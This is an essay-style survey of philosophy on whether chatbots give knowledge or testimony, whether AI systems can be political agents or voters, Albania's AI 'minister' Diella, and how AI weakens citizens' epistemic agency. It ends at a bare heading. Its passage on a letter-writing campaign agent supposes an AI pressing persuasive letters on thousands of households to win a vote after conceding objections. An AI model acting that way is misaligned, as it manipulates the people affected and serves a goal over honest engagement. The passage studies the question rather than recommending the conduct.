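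She could read the gauge on the bridge, where the water has pushed a marker up to its highest point, 3.2 metres, and left it there. She has to supply the rest herself, including what the marker means, why she should trust the gauge, and how much the wall can hold. Her belief is instrument-based, so if the reading is wrong, the gauge is faulty and nobody has misinformed her.

If an engineer tells her at a public meeting, her belief is testimony-based. She receives the complete claim from someone who intends her to believe it and who vouches for it by saying it. She can ask him how he knows. If the claim is false, he was mistaken, careless or lying, and she may have reason to blame him.

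She could also ask a chatbot. Its answer, too, is a complete claim that includes the wall and its limit, so she can question its content in a way that she can't question a number on a gauge. For example, the answer might omit that the council raised the wall in the spring. But no person composed the answer or vouched for it. In Coeckelbergh's summary of the proposal, a technology-based belief differs from a testimony-based one because its source is not human, and from an instrument-based one because its content is in natural language. Freiman's category lets philosophers examine both the claim and the machinery that produced it without attributing human-like agency to the machinery.

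One could object that the third category is unnecessary. Christopher Green, whose view Freiman and Miller discuss, argues that two beliefs should count as the same kind if they have the same content and epistemic status, the hearer forms them with the same ability, and they feel the same to her. He concludes that machine testimony is testimony. His argument overlooks the fact that if the claim turns out to be false, the resident can demand an explanation only from the engineer. A more serious difficulty for the third category is that many beliefs are mixed. If the chatbot links to the engineers' report and the resident reads it, her belief rests on their testimony, and the chatbot only helped her find it.

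Freiman (2024) later replaced the anthropocentric concept of testimony with "AI-testimony", which has three conditions. The content must be a proposition, no other human may be directly involved in generating and delivering it, and the hearer must perceive it as similar to a human's output. Because of the third condition, the classification depends partly on the hearer, so the same answer could be AI-testimony for one resident and not for another. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (2024) goes further and proposes a classification of beliefs that shifts the focus away from the AI's properties altogether.

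### Text without concern for truth

Critics also object to how chatbots produce their claims. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished lying from bullshit, which is speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that LLMs fit Frankfurt's description because their makers designed them to seem to describe the world accurately, rather than to do so. They classify the output as at least "soft" bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth. "Hard" bullshit also requires an attempt to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. On this view, "hallucination" is a misleading name for a chatbot's false statements because it suggests that the chatbot tried to perceive something and failed, when the same process also produces its true statements.

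The charge that chatbots produce bullshit is hard to reconcile with the arguments that machines aren't knowers. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects that Frankfurt was describing speakers who ought to care about the truth, and that a model without beliefs or goals is not such a speaker. If chatbots aren't speakers, any fault lies with the people who designed them to sound authoritative.

The charge is also less accurate for some models than for others. Butlin and Viebahn argue in *AI assertion* that a system can make assertions only if its outputs have a descriptive function, meaning roughly that they are there to say how things are. LLMs trained only to continue text fail this requirement. But developers now also reward models for factual accuracy, which gives the outputs of those models a much better claim to this function. These models may still lack concern for truth in a human sense,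 but their training now takes truth into account.

The related term "epistemia" describes an effect on the people who use these systems. Flechtner explains that Loru and colleagues introduced it in 2025 for the illusion of knowledge that arises when plausibility replaces verification. For example, a resident reads a fluent summary with exact figures and feels that someone must have checked it. She has epistemia even if every figure is correct, because the fluency convinced her and a false summary would have convinced her just as much. More accurate chatbots could make the problem worse by giving people fewer reasons to check.

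### Consequences for democracy

*LLMs, Truth, and Democracy* (Coeckelbergh, 2025) connects these problems with politics. False statements matter because deliberative, republican and epistemic theories of democracy all require citizens to base their decisions on true beliefs. They matter much less in the economist Joseph Schumpeter's minimal theory, in which voters only choose which elite will govern. Coeckelbergh does not claim that citizens were well informed before chatbots existed.

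Widespread confusion could do more damage than any particular falsehood. Coeckelbergh cites Hannah Arendt, who wrote in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* that the ideal subjects of totalitarian rule are people who no longer distinguish fact from fiction. Politicians can create that condition deliberately, using LLMs to produce contradictory claims easily, but it can also arise unintentionally. Citizens who hear only their own group's version of events may instead be too certain to listen or revise their views.

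Indifference to truth could then spread from machines to people. If citizens come to think that everyone, human or machine, is only trying to sound convincing, they have no reason to prefer the farmer's evidence about his fields to a good slogan, and in Coeckelbergh's words "the best bullshitter wins". This is the most speculative part of the argument. Coeckelbergh describes how such indifference would help demagogues but offers no evidence that using chatbots makes people care less about truth. Repeatedly seeing chatbots state errors with confidence might just as well make people more careful.

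Even true output can be a problem if it is out of date. Coeckelbergh, following the media scholar John Wihbey, warns of "epistemic anachronism", in which models trained on old text, and increasingly on text from other models, keep repeating past opinions. Democracies need to detect new opinions, including worries that people have not yet put into words. The danger is smaller for a chatbot that can search the web and find this morning's council minutes than for earlier models that relied on their training alone. But a search cannot find the worry of a resident who thinks the barrier is in the wrong place and has told nobody.

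Each of these harms can occur even if the chatbot isn't a knower, and some are more likely if people mistakenly treat it as one.

### What better performance could refute

AI systems now write mathematical proofs in a formal language, and a separate program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows logically. Other systems test their own code or check their drafts for errors. These abilities affect the four arguments and the related charges very differently.

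The charge of indifference to truth has little force against a system that keeps working until its proof passes the checker. Pritchard's claim that people cannot gain knowledge by trusting generative AI also fails in this case. That claim depends on safety, which is a stricter standard than reliability. A parachute that opens 99 per cent of the time is reliable, but it is unsafe if a design flaw makes it nearly fail every time. Pritchard thinks generative AI is unsafe in this sense, however often it is right. But a checked proof is safe, because a faulty step could not easily have passed the checker.

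Checked proofs also count against Hila's view. A system that proves a theorem nobody had proved before cannot merely be passing on what people have already justified, and its output contains a complete justification. Hila could reply that the system does not understand that justification, but that would be an objection about understanding rather than about what LLMs can contribute to knowledge.

Few such checks exist in politics. A program can confirm that the figures in the council's budget add up, but not that the barrier is worth $4.6 million. Even in mathematics, a proof checker cannot tell whether the formal statement matches the question people meant to ask. Epistemia and the problem of safety therefore remain serious for most questions voters ask chatbots.

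In 2020, Freiman and Miller made unusually testable claims about how human and machine assertion differ. They wrote that machines could not be playful or leave their scripts, and that machines made errors no human would make, such as charging a driver $81 billion for a tank of petrol. They expected these differences to last as long as machines were digital and ran on code. Chatbots still fit that description, but they joke and move between subjects without a script. They still make some errors that no human would make, but they can often notice when a number is absurd. Conversation cannot test the remaining difference on the list, that humans have moral worth and machines do not.

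Whether an AI system's performance could refute Wang's argument depends on what understanding is. If understanding consists of abilities such as explaining a claim, applying it to a new case and finding mistakes in it, there is already considerable evidence against Wang. If a perfect imitation could still lack understanding, no performance would be enough. Pritchard allows that future AI might genuinely understand its output and so qualify for trust, but it is hard to see how such a system could convince someone who attributes every success to imitation. Performance could not refute Swanepoel's argument either, if intentions are inner states that behaviour cannot establish. Alvarado's view is hard to refute for a different reason, which is that an excellent instrument for inquiry would also perform excellently. For the same reason, a system's successes and failures are poor evidence for Alvarado's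 view.

The argument from accountability does not depend on performance. Butlin and Viebahn also hold that a speaker can make assertions only if those who deal with it can sanction it. Doubling a chatbot's accuracy would not make it easier to sanction. A change in institutions might make a difference, such as a law that made a named person accountable for everything a system published.

### Children and organisations

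An argument that excludes machines may also exclude beings that plainly know things. Timaite and Castelle report in *Agents without Agency* that John Symons and Syed Abumusab object to accounts of agency based on adult human cognition because such accounts risk leaving out children. Symons and Abumusab propose a minimal, context-sensitive account that does not presume an agent has its own intentions or mental representations.

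The objection works against some of the arguments. Suppose a four-year-old runs in and says that there is water in the garden. She knows it, and now her parents do too. If "human-like understanding" means an adult's understanding of rivers and drainage, she lacks it, so Wang's argument needs a lower standard, which a machine could meet more easily. Swanepoel's argument doesn't exclude the child, since she ran in to tell her parents something. The argument from accountability does face a difficulty, because nobody holds a four-year-old fully responsible for the accuracy of her reports, yet she still knows there is water in the garden. A chatbot's lack of accountability therefore doesn't show that it knows nothing, only that it cannot give the kind of assurance that Penny gave Sam.

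The town council is almost the reverse case. It has no single mind that understands the flood report it publishes, and its members may have voted for the report for different reasons. Yet residents can challenge the council, sue it and make it issue a correction. The argument from intention need not exclude the council either. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, point out that law has never treated intent as a simple report on inner mental states. Courts routinely infer or impute intent, in both corporate and criminal law, to allocate blame and manage risk. They could attribute intent to an AI system in the same way, but this would not show that the system has a mind, any more than it shows that the council has one.

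### Relying on a system that cannot give its word

On this view, people may rely on an AI system but cannot hold it to what it says. Someone whose parachute fails is disappointed, but Pritchard notes that only a person can betray someone's trust. Assertions and promises also create commitments to particular people. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that chatbots produce the words without anyone taking on the commitments. A chatbot may apologize for giving a voter the wrong polling date, but according to Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, such an apology is only rote and cannot serve the important functions of a human one.

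*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) concludes that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. This is too strong if it covers every kind of justification, since tree rings justify beliefs about a tree's age without anyone taking responsibility for them. A chatbot with a good record on polling dates can be evidence in the same way. But it cannot provide the justification that comes from someone's word, so a voter needs her own reasons for thinking it reliable on the question she is asking.

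People who pass on a chatbot's text can supply some of the accountability it lacks. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) proposes that nobody should share such text as though a person had written it, because readers use a text to learn what its writer thinks. A campaign group that checks a chatbot's paragraph and prints it under its own name takes responsibility for the claim. If the group's leaflet promises that the barrier will add no more than $90 to a household's annual tax, a resident who is charged $140 can demand an explanation from the group. If she got the figure directly from the chatbot, she can ask it to explain the difference, but she will have to check its answer too.

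## Whether an AI system can be a political agent

An AI system can't be ruled out as a political agent just because it isn't human, since organisations also take part in politics. A campaign group that promises residents a tax increase of no more than $90 has no brain, and its members come and go. Residents can still argue with it, vote against what it wants and complain if the promise turns out to be wrong.

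### The comparison with organisations

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) compares AI systems with companies, courts and states. On this account, all of these can be goal-directed agents and can change the social world without being identical to any individual person.

Economists explain what firms do by treating them as rational actors, and political scientists do much the same with parties and states. List thinks that if people cannot make sense of something's behaviour without attributing beliefs and goals to it, they have a provisional reason to believe that it really has them, just as physicists have reason to believe in gravity because they need it to explain what they observe. This argument for treating organisations as agents does not cover every group of people. When residents of the river town fill sandbags, each of them acts, but the group is not an additional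 agent. The town council is a better candidate because it has procedures for forming a view and carrying it out.

A party's views can differ from its members' views, because counting what the members think about each question doesn't always produce a coherent position. Suppose a small party has a committee of three, and its rules commit it to backing a flood barrier if the flood risk is growing, the barrier would hold and the town can afford it. Each member rejects a different one of these claims and accepts the other two, so all three oppose the barrier. Yet each claim has a two-to-one majority. If the party votes on the claims and draws the conclusion, it backs a barrier that none of its members wants. If it votes only on the barrier, it rejects it, even though a majority accepts each reason for it. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit have studied results of this kind formally.

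An AI system is, if anything, more independent of its designers and users than a political party is of its members. The attitudes of a party's members determine the party's attitudes, however indirectly, while designers and users only influence an AI system. List compares designers and users to parents, who do a lot to shape their children but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults.

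List sets three conditions for intentional agency, the middle rung of the ladder of agency. An agent must represent how things are, have goals for how it would like them to be, and be able to act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in light of those representations. Unlike Dennett, List treats successful prediction of behaviour only as evidence of agency. None of the conditions depends on what the agent is made of, and on this view an organisation is a kind of AI system that runs on people instead of electronics.

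A fox meets these conditions, and nobody holds a fox responsible for the hens. To bear responsibility, an agent must meet three more:

- **Moral agency.** It can judge whether its choices are right or wrong and respond appropriately to those judgments.
- **Knowledge.** It has the information it needs to judge its choices, or reasonable access to it.
- **Control.** It has the control it needs to choose between its options.

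These are not conditions of political agency as such, but anyone who thinks that participants in politics must answer for what they do will want something like them. Here is roughly how they apply to a party, to a construction company that hopes to build the barrier, and to the AI agent that writes the campaign group's letters:

| Condition | Party | Construction company | Letter-writing AI agent |
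|---|---|---|---|
| Represents how things are | Polls, committee reports | Surveys, accounts | Council minutes and residents' replies |
| Has goals | A platform that its members adopt | Profit, and winning the contract | Support for the barrier, a goal that the group gave it |
| Acts on them | Campaigns, picks candidates | Bids, lobbies the council | Searches, drafts and sends letters |
| Moral agency | Yes, if someone inside can stop a dishonest leaflet | Yes, if its compliance department has real power | Disputed |
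| Knowledge | Usually | Usually | Only what its software and the group let it see |
| Control | Yes, within the law | Yes, within the law and its contracts | Partial, since the group can change the goal or shut it down |

The AI agent largely meets the first three conditions. Someone else set its goal, but a party's press officer acts politically even though others set many of her goals. The company's lobbying also shows that something can act politically without a vote or any convictions about flooding.

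Moral agency is harder to assess. Pettit calls an agent "conversable" if people can challenge it with reasons and get reasons back. Well-run organisations are conversable, and in 2021 List made no claim that any AI system was. Chatbots can now answer reasons with reasons. A resident who objects that the letter ignores the farmers' losses may well get a reply that concedes the point, but the same system might concede the opposite point to her neighbour an hour later. The real test is whether it stops sending the letter to the other 3,999 households, even though it was told to win the vote. Researchers can run that test, and there is no reason to expect every AI agent to behave the same way.

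List considers a further worry, that organisations are conversable only because the people inside them are, while an AI system has no members whose conscience it could rely on. List replies that conversability, like agency, might arise through a different mechanism in a machine. A conversable machine is therefore possible, but someone still has to show that a given system is one. Until then, List would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if somebody else takes on the liability.

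List credits the legal philosopher Migle Laukyte with an earlier and longer treatment of the same comparison, in papers from 2014 and 2017 that rely on similar conditions of responsibility. Laukyte also argues that if organisations count as legal persons because of what they can do, an AI system that can do the same things has an equal claim to legal personhood.

In 2026 Łukomski presented AI systems as quasi-autonomous participants in public communication, a weaker description that avoids the dispute about moral agency. The letter-writing AI agent seems to fit this description, since it answers residents, adapts to their replies and draws further replies from them. One can accept the description and still doubt that the agent has ever made a moral judgment.

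### Arendt on action

Hannah Arendt's conception of politics implies that the comparison with organisations is the wrong starting point. In *The Human Condition* (1958) she distinguished action from labour, which keeps people alive, and from work, which makes lasting things. To act is to begin something new, and a person can do it only among others who are her equals but differ from her. Arendt also thought that people reveal who they are through speech and action. She contrasted this with what they are, meaning the qualities they share with others, such as being a farmer or an engineer.

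Suppose a farmer declares at a town meeting that he will never sell his lower field to the council. He has told his neighbours his preference, but he has also shown them something of himself and started a chain of events that neither he nor they can control. Arendt thought that people live with this unpredictability by making promises, and that they live with being unable to undo what they have done by forgiving one another. Promising and forgiving both require someone who remains the same person afterwards.

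A language model can easily produce a sentence that nobody has written before, so novelty in the ordinary sense doesn't separate it from the farmer. The difference is that when the farmer speaks, a particular person begins something. One LLM can write the farmer's speech and the council's angry reply in the same minute, in separate conversations, and neither text reveals who the model is. If the campaign group deletes its AI agent and installs a fresh copy, residents may not know whether they are dealing with the same participant, or whether the old one's promises still hold.

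This objection is stronger against a bare chatbot than against an AI agent that keeps its memory for years and becomes known in the town for particular positions. Such an agent would have a history of its own, but it would still risk little by speaking, whereas the farmer has to go on living next to the people he has annoyed.

Organisations also have difficulty meeting Arendt's standard. A party's members appear among people as distinct individuals and act together, but the party itself does not appear as a distinct someone. An Arendtian would therefore reject List's claim that a party is itself an agent, regardless of their view of AI. Anyone who finds it obvious that parties act has a reason to treat Arendt's account as a description of one valuable kind of political action, perhaps the best kind, rather than all political action.

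### Who belongs to the people

Companies lobby and pay for campaigns, but they can vote in almost no elections. A right to take part in politics needs a separate argument, and democratic theorists use two main principles to decide who has that right, or who belongs to the *demos*, the people who govern themselves. The all-affected principle includes everyone whose interests a decision affects, and the all-subjected principle includes everyone whom the decision binds. A farmer who lives just outside the town boundary has a claim under the all-affected principle, because the barrier would push water onto his fields, but not under the all-subjected principle, because he pays no tax to the town.

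Both principles describe a relation to a decision, but neither specifies what kind of thing can have that relation. This omission hardly mattered while everyone assumed the candidates were human beings, but AI makes it noticeable.

The philosopher John Basl has argued that anything organised towards an end has minimal interests, because events can help or hinder that end. A plant has such interests, and so does a goal-directed AI system. If the town bans automated letters, it frustrates the letter-writing AI agent's goal, so the all-affected principle would give the agent a say. But the principle would also give a say to every tree on the riverbank. To avoid this, the principle's defenders have to decide which interests count, which means making a claim about political patiency.

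Kim Angell proposes counting only the interest in leading a life of one's own choosing. A future AI system that made and revised plans for its own existence would qualify. Small children would not, which is a serious problem because they too are political patients. Requiring conscious experience seems more plausible. That threshold includes small children and many animals but excludes any system that has no experiences.

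List also treats consciousness, or at least the potential for it, as necessary for mattering in one's own right. The paper argues that conventional computers lack the dense internal feedback found in the mammalian cortex, so today's systems are very probably not conscious, though machines with a more brain-like design might be. The argument relies mainly on integrated information theory, which many neuroscientists reject. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on what a system computes, whatever its physical wiring, will find it less convincing.

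The all-subjected principle has a similar gap, but this one concerns agency. The principle leaves open what it takes for a law to bind something. There are at least three answers, each more demanding than the last.

On a purely legal reading, the law binds whatever it recognises as a legal person. Legislators can grant that status almost at will. New Zealand's parliament has granted it to a river, and a parliament could grant it to chatbots. Membership of the *demos* would then depend on how legislators write the law, and the river would have as strong a claim to it as a chatbot.

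A second reading adds that the subject must be able to comply, which excludes the river but not necessarily AI. Compliance is harder than it looks, though. In 2017 the legal scholar Henry Prakken examined whether self-driving cars could obey Dutch traffic law and found that the rules conflict, contain vague terms and require judgment. Language models now interpret vague rules far better than the systems of that time, so this is becoming less of an obstacle.

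The third reading draws on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that law claims legitimate authority over its subjects. To be subject to such a claim, one must be able to recognise it, which means judging whether the law deserves obedience. Two drivers might stop at a red light on an empty road at night, one for fear of a camera and the other because she thinks she ought to obey the law. They behave identically, but only the second treats the law as an authority. An AI system that never breaks a rule might resemble either driver, or neither. It is doubtful that any AI system will ever clearly meet this condition, because that would require moral judgment of its own and not just reliable conduct.

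A plausible account of membership requires both patiency and agency. A machine that could suffer would still have no use for a ballot if it could not form a political judgment. Excellent judgment would not be enough either if the machine had no freedom or welfare for a vote to protect.

A 2025 thought experiment challenges this conclusion by imagining Emma, a human-like AI that has no say in the rules that govern it. The strength of the challenge depends largely on what "human-like" means. If Emma can be harmed by a rule and can argue against it, excluding Emma starts to look like the exclusions of women and the poor that democracies once defended. But if Emma only talks like someone with those capacities, the rules wrong nobody. The thought experiment supports a claim about what a society would owe such a being if one existed, but it gives no evidence that one does.

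Emma could also be copied, unlike the members of any excluded human group. In a town with 10,000 voters, a company that created 10,001 Emmas before the referendum would decide the result. A society that admitted AI systems to the *demos* would first need a way of counting them. If it counted each copy as one voter, human beings might no longer have equal votes.

### An AI minister and chatbot candidates

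A government can give an AI system a political title without answering any of these questions, as Albania did in September 2025. Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, which had started that January as a chatbot on the state's online services portal, as a minister who would make public tenders "100% incorruptible", in words quoted by DW.

On 18 September, a figure in traditional costume addressed parliament on the chamber's screens. DW reported that it said, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." Opposition members banged on their desks, and the session ended after 25 minutes. The opposition boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament, according to Fortune (2025).

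President Bajram Begaj's decree made Rama directly responsible for Diella, as the Tirana Times noted, and a state agency, AKSHI, runs the system. The IT expert Besmir Semanaj told DW that there was no public evidence that Diella had become an autonomous decision-maker. In August 2026, almost a year after the appointment, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) still described monitoring purchases and evaluating tenders as things that Rama said Diella would do "eventually". However, Charter97 cites analysts at the German Council on Foreign Relations who credited Diella with making procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. If they are right, Diella has been of some help to officials, but that is very different from making decisions as a minister does.

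Thirty-nine deputies of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the presidential decrees that concerned Diella. According to Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI, ended up*, they argued that nobody should delegate public tasks to a mechanism, because it cannot take responsibility for its choices. The court rejected their request by a majority on 8 October 2026, but it also held that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, according to Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026). The full decision followed in November. Koha Jonë's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e 39 deputetëve të PD për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports two of its grounds, that the provisions on Diella laid down no legal rules and that they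 created no new ministry.

The deputies lost because the court did not think Diella held any power they could challenge. Rama had also moved toward describing Diella as a tool, calling it an "instrument" of artificial intelligence at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

Diella's speeches also touched on patiency, and Charter97 quotes the avatar's claim to have "no personal ambitions or interests". The main attraction of the idea was that nobody can bribe a minister who wants nothing, but the people who run the system can still be bribed. Prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group and taking kickbacks, IntelliNews reports. The avatar's face and voice belong to the actress Anila Bisha, who has gone to court, arguing that she agreed to lend them only to the assistant on the services portal. The government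 denies wrongdoing.

Critics quoted by the Lowy Institute speak of "avatar democracy", a simulation of accountability. One observer joked that governments would soon "blame the bot" for unpopular decisions. The court's ruling makes that excuse harder to use in Albania, at least legally.

Chatbots have stood for election through human candidates. In the British general election of 2024, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton as "AI Steve". Under his plan, a chatbot would talk to constituents and gather their views, and he would vote in Parliament accordingly. He received 179 votes. In Cheyenne, Wyoming, Victor Miller ran for mayor that year on a promise to let a customised chatbot called VIC make the decisions, and also lost. If either man had won, he would have held the office himself and could have overruled the chatbot.

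### Replacing representatives or delegating to a machine

Theodore Lechterman's essay "The Perfect Politician" points out that different proposals for bringing AI into politics reflect different assumptions about why democracy is valuable. If a machine made better decisions than a town council, someone who holds an epistemic account of legitimacy, which values democracy for the quality of its decisions, would have little reason to keep the council. On a procedural account, even a wiser machine could not replace the council, because residents would lose their equal part in choosing and dismissing those who govern them.

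Liat Lavi's "One Person, One Bot" proposes replacing most representatives by giving every citizen an AI agent that serves as a personal political delegate, which would make direct democracy possible in large societies. For example, a resident who has no time to read 200 council motions a year could have her AI agent vote on all of them.

The result then depends on what kind of errors the AI agents make. Suppose that 5,100 of the town's 10,000 voters favour the barrier, and that each agent misreads its citizen 5 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, the expected count in favour is 5,100 × 0.95 + 4,900 × 0.05, or 5,090, with a standard deviation of about 22. The barrier still wins almost every time. Suppose instead that all the agents run on the same LLM, which has a slight tendency to read doubts about cost as opposition. If it records 5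 per cent of supporters as opponents and no opponents as supporters, the expected count falls to 4,845 and the barrier loses, even though the agents are as accurate as before on supporters' votes and perfectly accurate on opponents' votes.

The proposal also raises the question of agency in practice. The resident has never thought about most of the 200 motions, so her AI agent has to work out what she would want, and perhaps bargain with her neighbours' AI agents, supporting one motion in return for their support on another. At some point it is making political judgments on her behalf, which a delegate that only passed on instructions would not need to do. She can overrule it, but only on the motions she takes the trouble to look at.

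### What current systems can and cannot do

The letter-writing AI agent already performs political actions under List's undemanding account of intentional agency, because its goal concerns a public decision. It is hard to deny this while accepting that a construction company can lobby. Judging by the public evidence, Diella is closer to an LLM that only answers prompts, despite its ministerial title.

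Current systems only partly meet the standard for political judgment. They can competently assess the barrier on request, and a proposal like Lavi's would rely on that ability, but they seldom choose which political ends to pursue, so they still lack the role-autonomy of a campaign manager. None of them is a distinct someone in Arendt's sense. It remains an open question whether they make moral judgments that govern their conduct, as responsibility requires, and the answer may vary by system.

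The case for political patiency is the weakest, because patiency depends on consciousness, and there is no accepted test for consciousness in machines. Without patiency, there is no good case for giving an AI system a vote, even if it had better judgment than most voters.

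## The view that AI harms democracy by weakening citizens' control over their beliefs

An AI system that knows nothing and takes no part in politics could still harm democracy by weakening voters' control over their own beliefs. Mark Coeckelbergh has developed this idea in a series of works since 2022. They leave open whether AI is an agent and focus on its effect on this control, which is people's epistemic agency in the narrow sense.

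### The argument in four steps

Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Democracy, epistemic agency, and AI*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Democracy needs citizens with political agency, who can judge political questions and act on their judgment.
2. Political agency needs epistemic agency, because citizens who have no control over their political beliefs are not expressing a judgment of their own when they vote or argue.
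3. AI makes it harder for citizens to form, question and revise their political beliefs.
4. AI therefore endangers democracy.

The second step is most convincing in extreme cases. A woman brainwashed by a regime can still vote, but her ballot records the regime's opinion. Coeckelbergh thinks this matters even if citizens only vote, and matters more if they also deliberate. Someone with a procedural account of legitimacy could disagree. On that account, legitimacy requires little more than that each person has one vote, and a resident of the river town who opposes the flood barrier only because her father did still has hers. But even on that account, it is a problem if one person can steer a thousand neighbours' votes, because that person has far more than an equal say.

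The conclusion is also limited. Democracy needs some epistemic agency, so losing some of it is dangerous only if the loss is large or widespread enough. Coeckelbergh usually writes of risks, and *Why AI Undermines Democracy and What To Do About It* (Coeckelbergh, 2024) criticizes only AI as people currently develop and use it. The book also discusses what AI could do for democracy.

### Claire and the three routes

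Coeckelbergh explains the third step with an example from Bondy's *Epistemic Deontologism and Strong Doxastic Voluntarism* (2015). Claire grew up in a racist environment and came to believe that white people like her are superior to others. Later she learns that no scientific evidence supports this. Coeckelbergh asks whether Claire, if AI shapes what she reads, will manage to drop the belief or at least stop relying on it when she decides how to treat people.

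Someone might manipulate her deliberately. A politician who benefits from racism could use AI to profile her and target her with propaganda, or try to confuse her about what is true. Coeckelbergh gives the real example of Cambridge Analytica, a data firm that worked with Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The campaign used Facebook data to target voters by personality type, and used AI to test thousands of versions of an advertisement. The people running the campaign, rather than the AI, intended to manipulate voters. How much such targeting changes votes is a separate question that experiments on persuasion can address.

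Claire could also end up in an epistemic bubble without anyone intending it. Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* defines an epistemic bubble as a social structure that leaves out relevant voices, perhaps by accident. Someone who gets all her news from friends who are professors of aesthetics will hear about new operas but might miss her country's slide into fascism. A recommendation algorithm can put Claire in a similar bubble by showing her whatever people with similar histories clicked on. The company intends to keep her attention and sell advertising, and the effect on her racism is a by-product. Claire also contributes if she blocks people who disagree with her.

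A bubble also makes people overconfident. Nguyen borrows Wittgenstein's example of a reader who checks a headline by looking at more copies of the same newspaper. If Claire follows people because they agree with her, their agreement is little evidence that she is right.

Nguyen distinguishes bubbles, whose members lack information from outside, from echo chambers, whose members have learned to distrust everyone outside. Supplying the missing information can burst a bubble, but it may strengthen an echo chamber. In 2016, members of an online forum believed that a pizza restaurant in Washington was the site of a child trafficking ring. One of them went there with a rifle, found no captive children and gave himself up to the police. Other forum members decided he was a paid actor and took this as further proof of the conspiracy. Nguyen thinks people usually build or maintain echo chambers on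 purpose, because they are useful for gaining power. Nguyen's main example is the audience of the American talk radio host Rush Limbaugh, which formed without AI.

Claire probably grew up in an echo chamber, since white supremacists give many reasons to distrust outsiders. Nguyen describes a real person in her position, Derek Black, the child of a neo-Nazi and a teenage star of white nationalist radio. At college almost everyone shunned Black, but a Jewish student, Matthew Stevenson, kept inviting Black to Shabbat dinners. Black slowly came to trust Stevenson, left the movement and spent years building a new view of the world. If Claire's case is similar, her main obstacle is whom she trusts, and an algorithm that showed her more opposing views would not change that. Coeckelbergh proposes changing algorithms to disrupt bubbles, but concedes that more varied information may not help people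 in echo chambers.

The remaining route is what Coeckelbergh calls the defaulting of statistical knowledge. AI finds correlations, and people who can easily get one may not look for its cause. Suppose Claire reads that 60 per cent of white residents in her town own their homes, compared with 40 per cent of black residents. She might take this as support for her old belief. But suppose also that 70 per cent of homeowners' children and 20 per cent of renters' children own homes, whatever their race, and that 80 per cent of white residents and 40 per cent of black residents had parents who owned their homes. These figures produce the same gap (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20 = 60, and 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 20 = 40). The correlation is real, but parents' home ownership explains it, and that may reflect earlier discrimination.

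This is the least convincing of the three routes. A printed census table could mislead Claire in the same way, and Coeckelbergh replies only that AI makes such figures more readily available. The 2022 paper also combines two different problems. One is that people see statistics without explanations. The other is that algorithms use statistics to choose what people see, as when someone searching for information about COVID-19 gets conspiracy theories because other people who searched for it believed them. The second problem is another way of creating a bubble.

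Only manipulation requires anyone to intend that Claire stay racist, though a manipulator can also exploit a bubble or a correlation that arose by accident. None of the routes requires AI to intend anything. Coeckelbergh writes that the "AI" that citizens fear is always AI that other people are using.

### Having a capacity and exercising it

Coeckelbergh compares these influences with nudging, which means steering people's choices by rearranging their options without removing any. A supermarket that displays organic food prominently still lets customers buy whatever they like. Similarly, nobody forbids Claire to change her mind, but doing so takes more effort than keeping her belief. The comparison fits manipulation better than bubbles. Someone nudges people with an aim in mind, and people can object to that aim if they discover it, whereas an algorithm can push Claire towards racism without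 anyone having chosen that direction.

On this account, AI leaves Claire's capacity for epistemic agency intact but makes it harder to exercise. Similarly, a pianist without access to a piano still knows how to play.

Controlling one's beliefs can become harder in quite different ways, however. Simion argues in *On Exercising Epistemic Agency* that people exercise epistemic agency whenever their capacity to respond to evidence is unobstructed, even if they respond badly. In one of Simion's examples, George ignores a female expert and believes a male colleague who is a notorious liar, and the failure is his own. But when a suspect makes a false confession after interrogators have deprived him of sleep, the interrogators have interfered with his capacity to respond to evidence.

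If a feed hides the evidence from Claire, something is plausibly obstructing her. But if she sees the evidence and scrolls past it because her old belief is comfortable, she is more like George, and it is misleading to say that AI has diminished her agency. Coeckelbergh's phrase "epistemic laziness" fits this second case better.

### Do people control their beliefs at all?

The second step of the argument assumes that people have some control over their beliefs, but many philosophers reject doxastic voluntarism, the view that people can control their beliefs voluntarily. Bondy presents the problem as three claims that are plausible separately but cannot all be true:

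- There are some beliefs that people ought to have and others that they ought not to have.
- People have no voluntary control over their beliefs.
- People have no obligations about things they cannot control.

Bondy's solution is to distinguish active and passive aspects of belief and apply obligations only to the active ones. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, Bondy holds that people have voluntary control over what they accept, but not over what feels true to them. This would explain why Coeckelbergh counts it as progress if Claire merely stops relying on her belief. She might still feel superior but refuse to base her hiring decisions on that feeling.

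Simion argues that people have control over belief itself. Sceptics object that believing is a state, like being tall, and not something one does. Simion replies that sitting in a chair is also a state, yet people can control whether they sit in a way that they can't control their height. Simion also points out that people constantly criticise each other's beliefs, and that those criticised usually defend their beliefs instead of replying that they had no choice. A sceptic could answer that this practice is a mistake, but would then have to accept that the mistake is very widespread.

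Coeckelbergh needs only the moderate, "medium voluntarist" position that belief depends partly on the will and partly on one's surroundings. This position supports the third step. If people control their beliefs mainly by choosing what to read and whom to ask, an algorithm that makes those choices for them takes over much of that control.

### Was belief ever independent?

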